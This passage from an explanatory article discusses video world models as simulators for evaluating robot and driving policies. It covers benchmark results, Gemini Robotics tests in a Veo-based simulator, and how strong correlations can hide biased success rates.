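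Information about speed can also be lost during a rollout. The hanging lamps in Li and colleagues' simulations would take about a minute to settle, but the models generated only two seconds of video at a time. Each new section was generated from the last two seconds of the model's own video, so those frames had to show how fast the lamp was moving and in which direction. If they didn't show this accurately, the rollout could go wrong even if the model had learned the law of motion correctly.

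*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers, lists other common problems, such as shapes that drift during long rollouts and identical actions that have different effects at different times. Of the 163 papers that presented a system, only 6 included a way to read out the state of objects or their physical properties while the simulator was running. With the other systems, an engineer who wants to know whether a cup has drifted has to estimate its position from the generated images.

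Consistency is especially important for interactive worlds like those of Google DeepMind's Genie 2 and Genie 3. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepMind released both through technical reports or blog posts instead of formal papers. That gives outsiders less information for checking how long such a world stays consistent.

### Does the simulator help an agent choose?

A simulator with visible flaws can still be useful if it leads to better decisions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested this in a *closed loop* much like model-predictive control, with a world model generating a video of each plan that the agent proposes. All the tasks took place in conventional simulators:

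| Task | Policy | Success without a world model | Success with the best one tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | Vision-language model | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | Vision-language model | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Handle objects with an arm | Vision-language model | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Handle objects with an arm | 3D diffusion policy | 24.0% | 44.7% |

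World models helped most when the agent needed to know what it would see from another position. In object-handling tasks, they gave the stronger policy 4 more successes in 200 attempts. The weaker policy improved much more, but only enough to match the vision-language model working without a world model. Contact, friction and exact arm movements are harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

Visual quality did not determine which models were most useful. A video generator with 1.5 billion parameters, trained further on actions and their results, reached 61.0% in the recognition task, compared with 59.5% for a much larger and newer generator without that training. Models generally succeeded more often when their videos matched the requested movement more closely. However, the best result came from Runway's Gen4, a commercial generator that received only text prompts, so training on actions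 is not the only way to get a useful model.

More computation also raised the small model's success rate, from 53.4% when it generated an average of 3 videos per attempt to 61.0% when it generated 11.

*WorldArena* (2026) found a similar mismatch between appearance and usefulness. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored highest for visual quality but improved little on measures designed for robots. Models built for robots did better on structure and interaction.

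### Testing Gemini Robotics in a Veo simulator

Comparing robot policies takes hundreds of real trials, and some of the most important situations are dangerous to set up. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested policies in a video model instead. The team fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate views from four cameras, given an image and a series of robot poses. The policy uses these views to choose its next movements, and Veo then generates what the cameras would see.

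The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on a two-armed robot. In familiar conditions, the simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones, although they were too low.

The team also used an image editor to change the background, add distracting objects or replace the object the robot had to handle. For one policy, the simulator ranked these changes correctly by difficulty, and the correlation with real success was 0.86, though this figure comes from only a handful of conditions. The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because every policy did badly.

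Edited scenes also revealed dangerous behaviour. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved just as unsafely. A simulator can be useful for such tests even if the success rates it predicts are wrong, because people can check each suspected danger separately. A simulated run without an accident is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe.

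Each simulated attempt lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge whether it had succeeded. New objects sometimes appeared spontaneously during contact. The Gemini Robotics Team does not say how much robot data it used to adapt Veo, so it is hard to estimate how much a similar simulator for another robot would need.

### The right ranking with the wrong success rates

A high correlation can hide large errors. Suppose a simulator turns 25% of real failures into successes and 5% of real successes into failures. For a policy with a real success rate r, the simulated rate is

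simulated rate = 0.95 × r + 0.25 × (1 − r)

Three policies would then get these results:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 39% |
| B | 50% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 81% |

The simulator ranks the three policies correctly, with a correlation of 1, but it makes policy A look almost twice as good as it is. Its results are good enough for choosing between the three, but not for deciding whether A is ready for a kitchen. If engineers know the two error rates from real trials, they can work backwards from the simulated success rate to the real one.

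The ranking depends on the simulator making the same errors for every policy. Suppose policy D succeeds 40% of the time, and most of its failures are near misses, which the simulator often shows as successes. If the simulator does this for half of D's failures, D scores 0.95 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 68% and wrongly overtakes B. This is especially likely if D trained inside the simulator and learned to exploit its errors.

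*ProWorld* (2026) shows the first kind of error in a comparison with real robots. Its simulator handled tasks lasting more than half a minute, and its success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones across 12 combinations of policy and task. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano, used as a simulator in the same test, had a correlation of 0.67. With all rates in percent, the line that best fits ProWorld's results is

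simulated rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.5

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would therefore appear to succeed about 19% of the time. Before the developers added recordings of failures to the training data, the correlation was already 0.93, but the same policy would have appeared to succeed 26% of the time. Adding the recordings hardly changed the correlation but removed a good part of the error for weak policies.

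*DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar improvement from training on counterfactual actions. The original model predicted successful endings for failed grasps, and its success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points. The additional training reduced the average error to 7.1 points. The test compared the model with a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

A simulator may also predict how often a policy fails but not why. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the model whose success rates agreed best with the reference had a correlation of 0.60 for success, but 0.46 for planning failures and 0.35 for execution failures. Engineers who used the model to decide what to fix might collect the wrong training data.

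### What would have happened on this road

Developers of self-driving cars also need dangerous scenes that they cannot stage. The Gemini Robotics Team cites GAIA-3, a world model that the self-driving company Wayve presented in 2025, as a related example of editing scenes to evaluate safety.

Suppose a driving recording shows a child running out from behind a van, and an engineer wants to know whether braking two seconds earlier would have prevented a collision. The footage from before the braking point contains no evidence of the child, so a world model given only that footage may generate a plausible drive down an empty street, which would not answer the engineer's question.

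*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) argues that current driving models predict a general future for the new action and ignore what the rest of the recording shows. To measure the error, the researchers used CARLA, a conventional driving simulator that can rerun the same scene with a different action. In one example, the model's prediction for an accelerating car left out something that had emerged in the original drive, although the rerun showed that it would still have appeared. A plausible future may be enough for testing a policy on many invented streets, but to investigate a particular crash, the model also needs the footage of what happened next.
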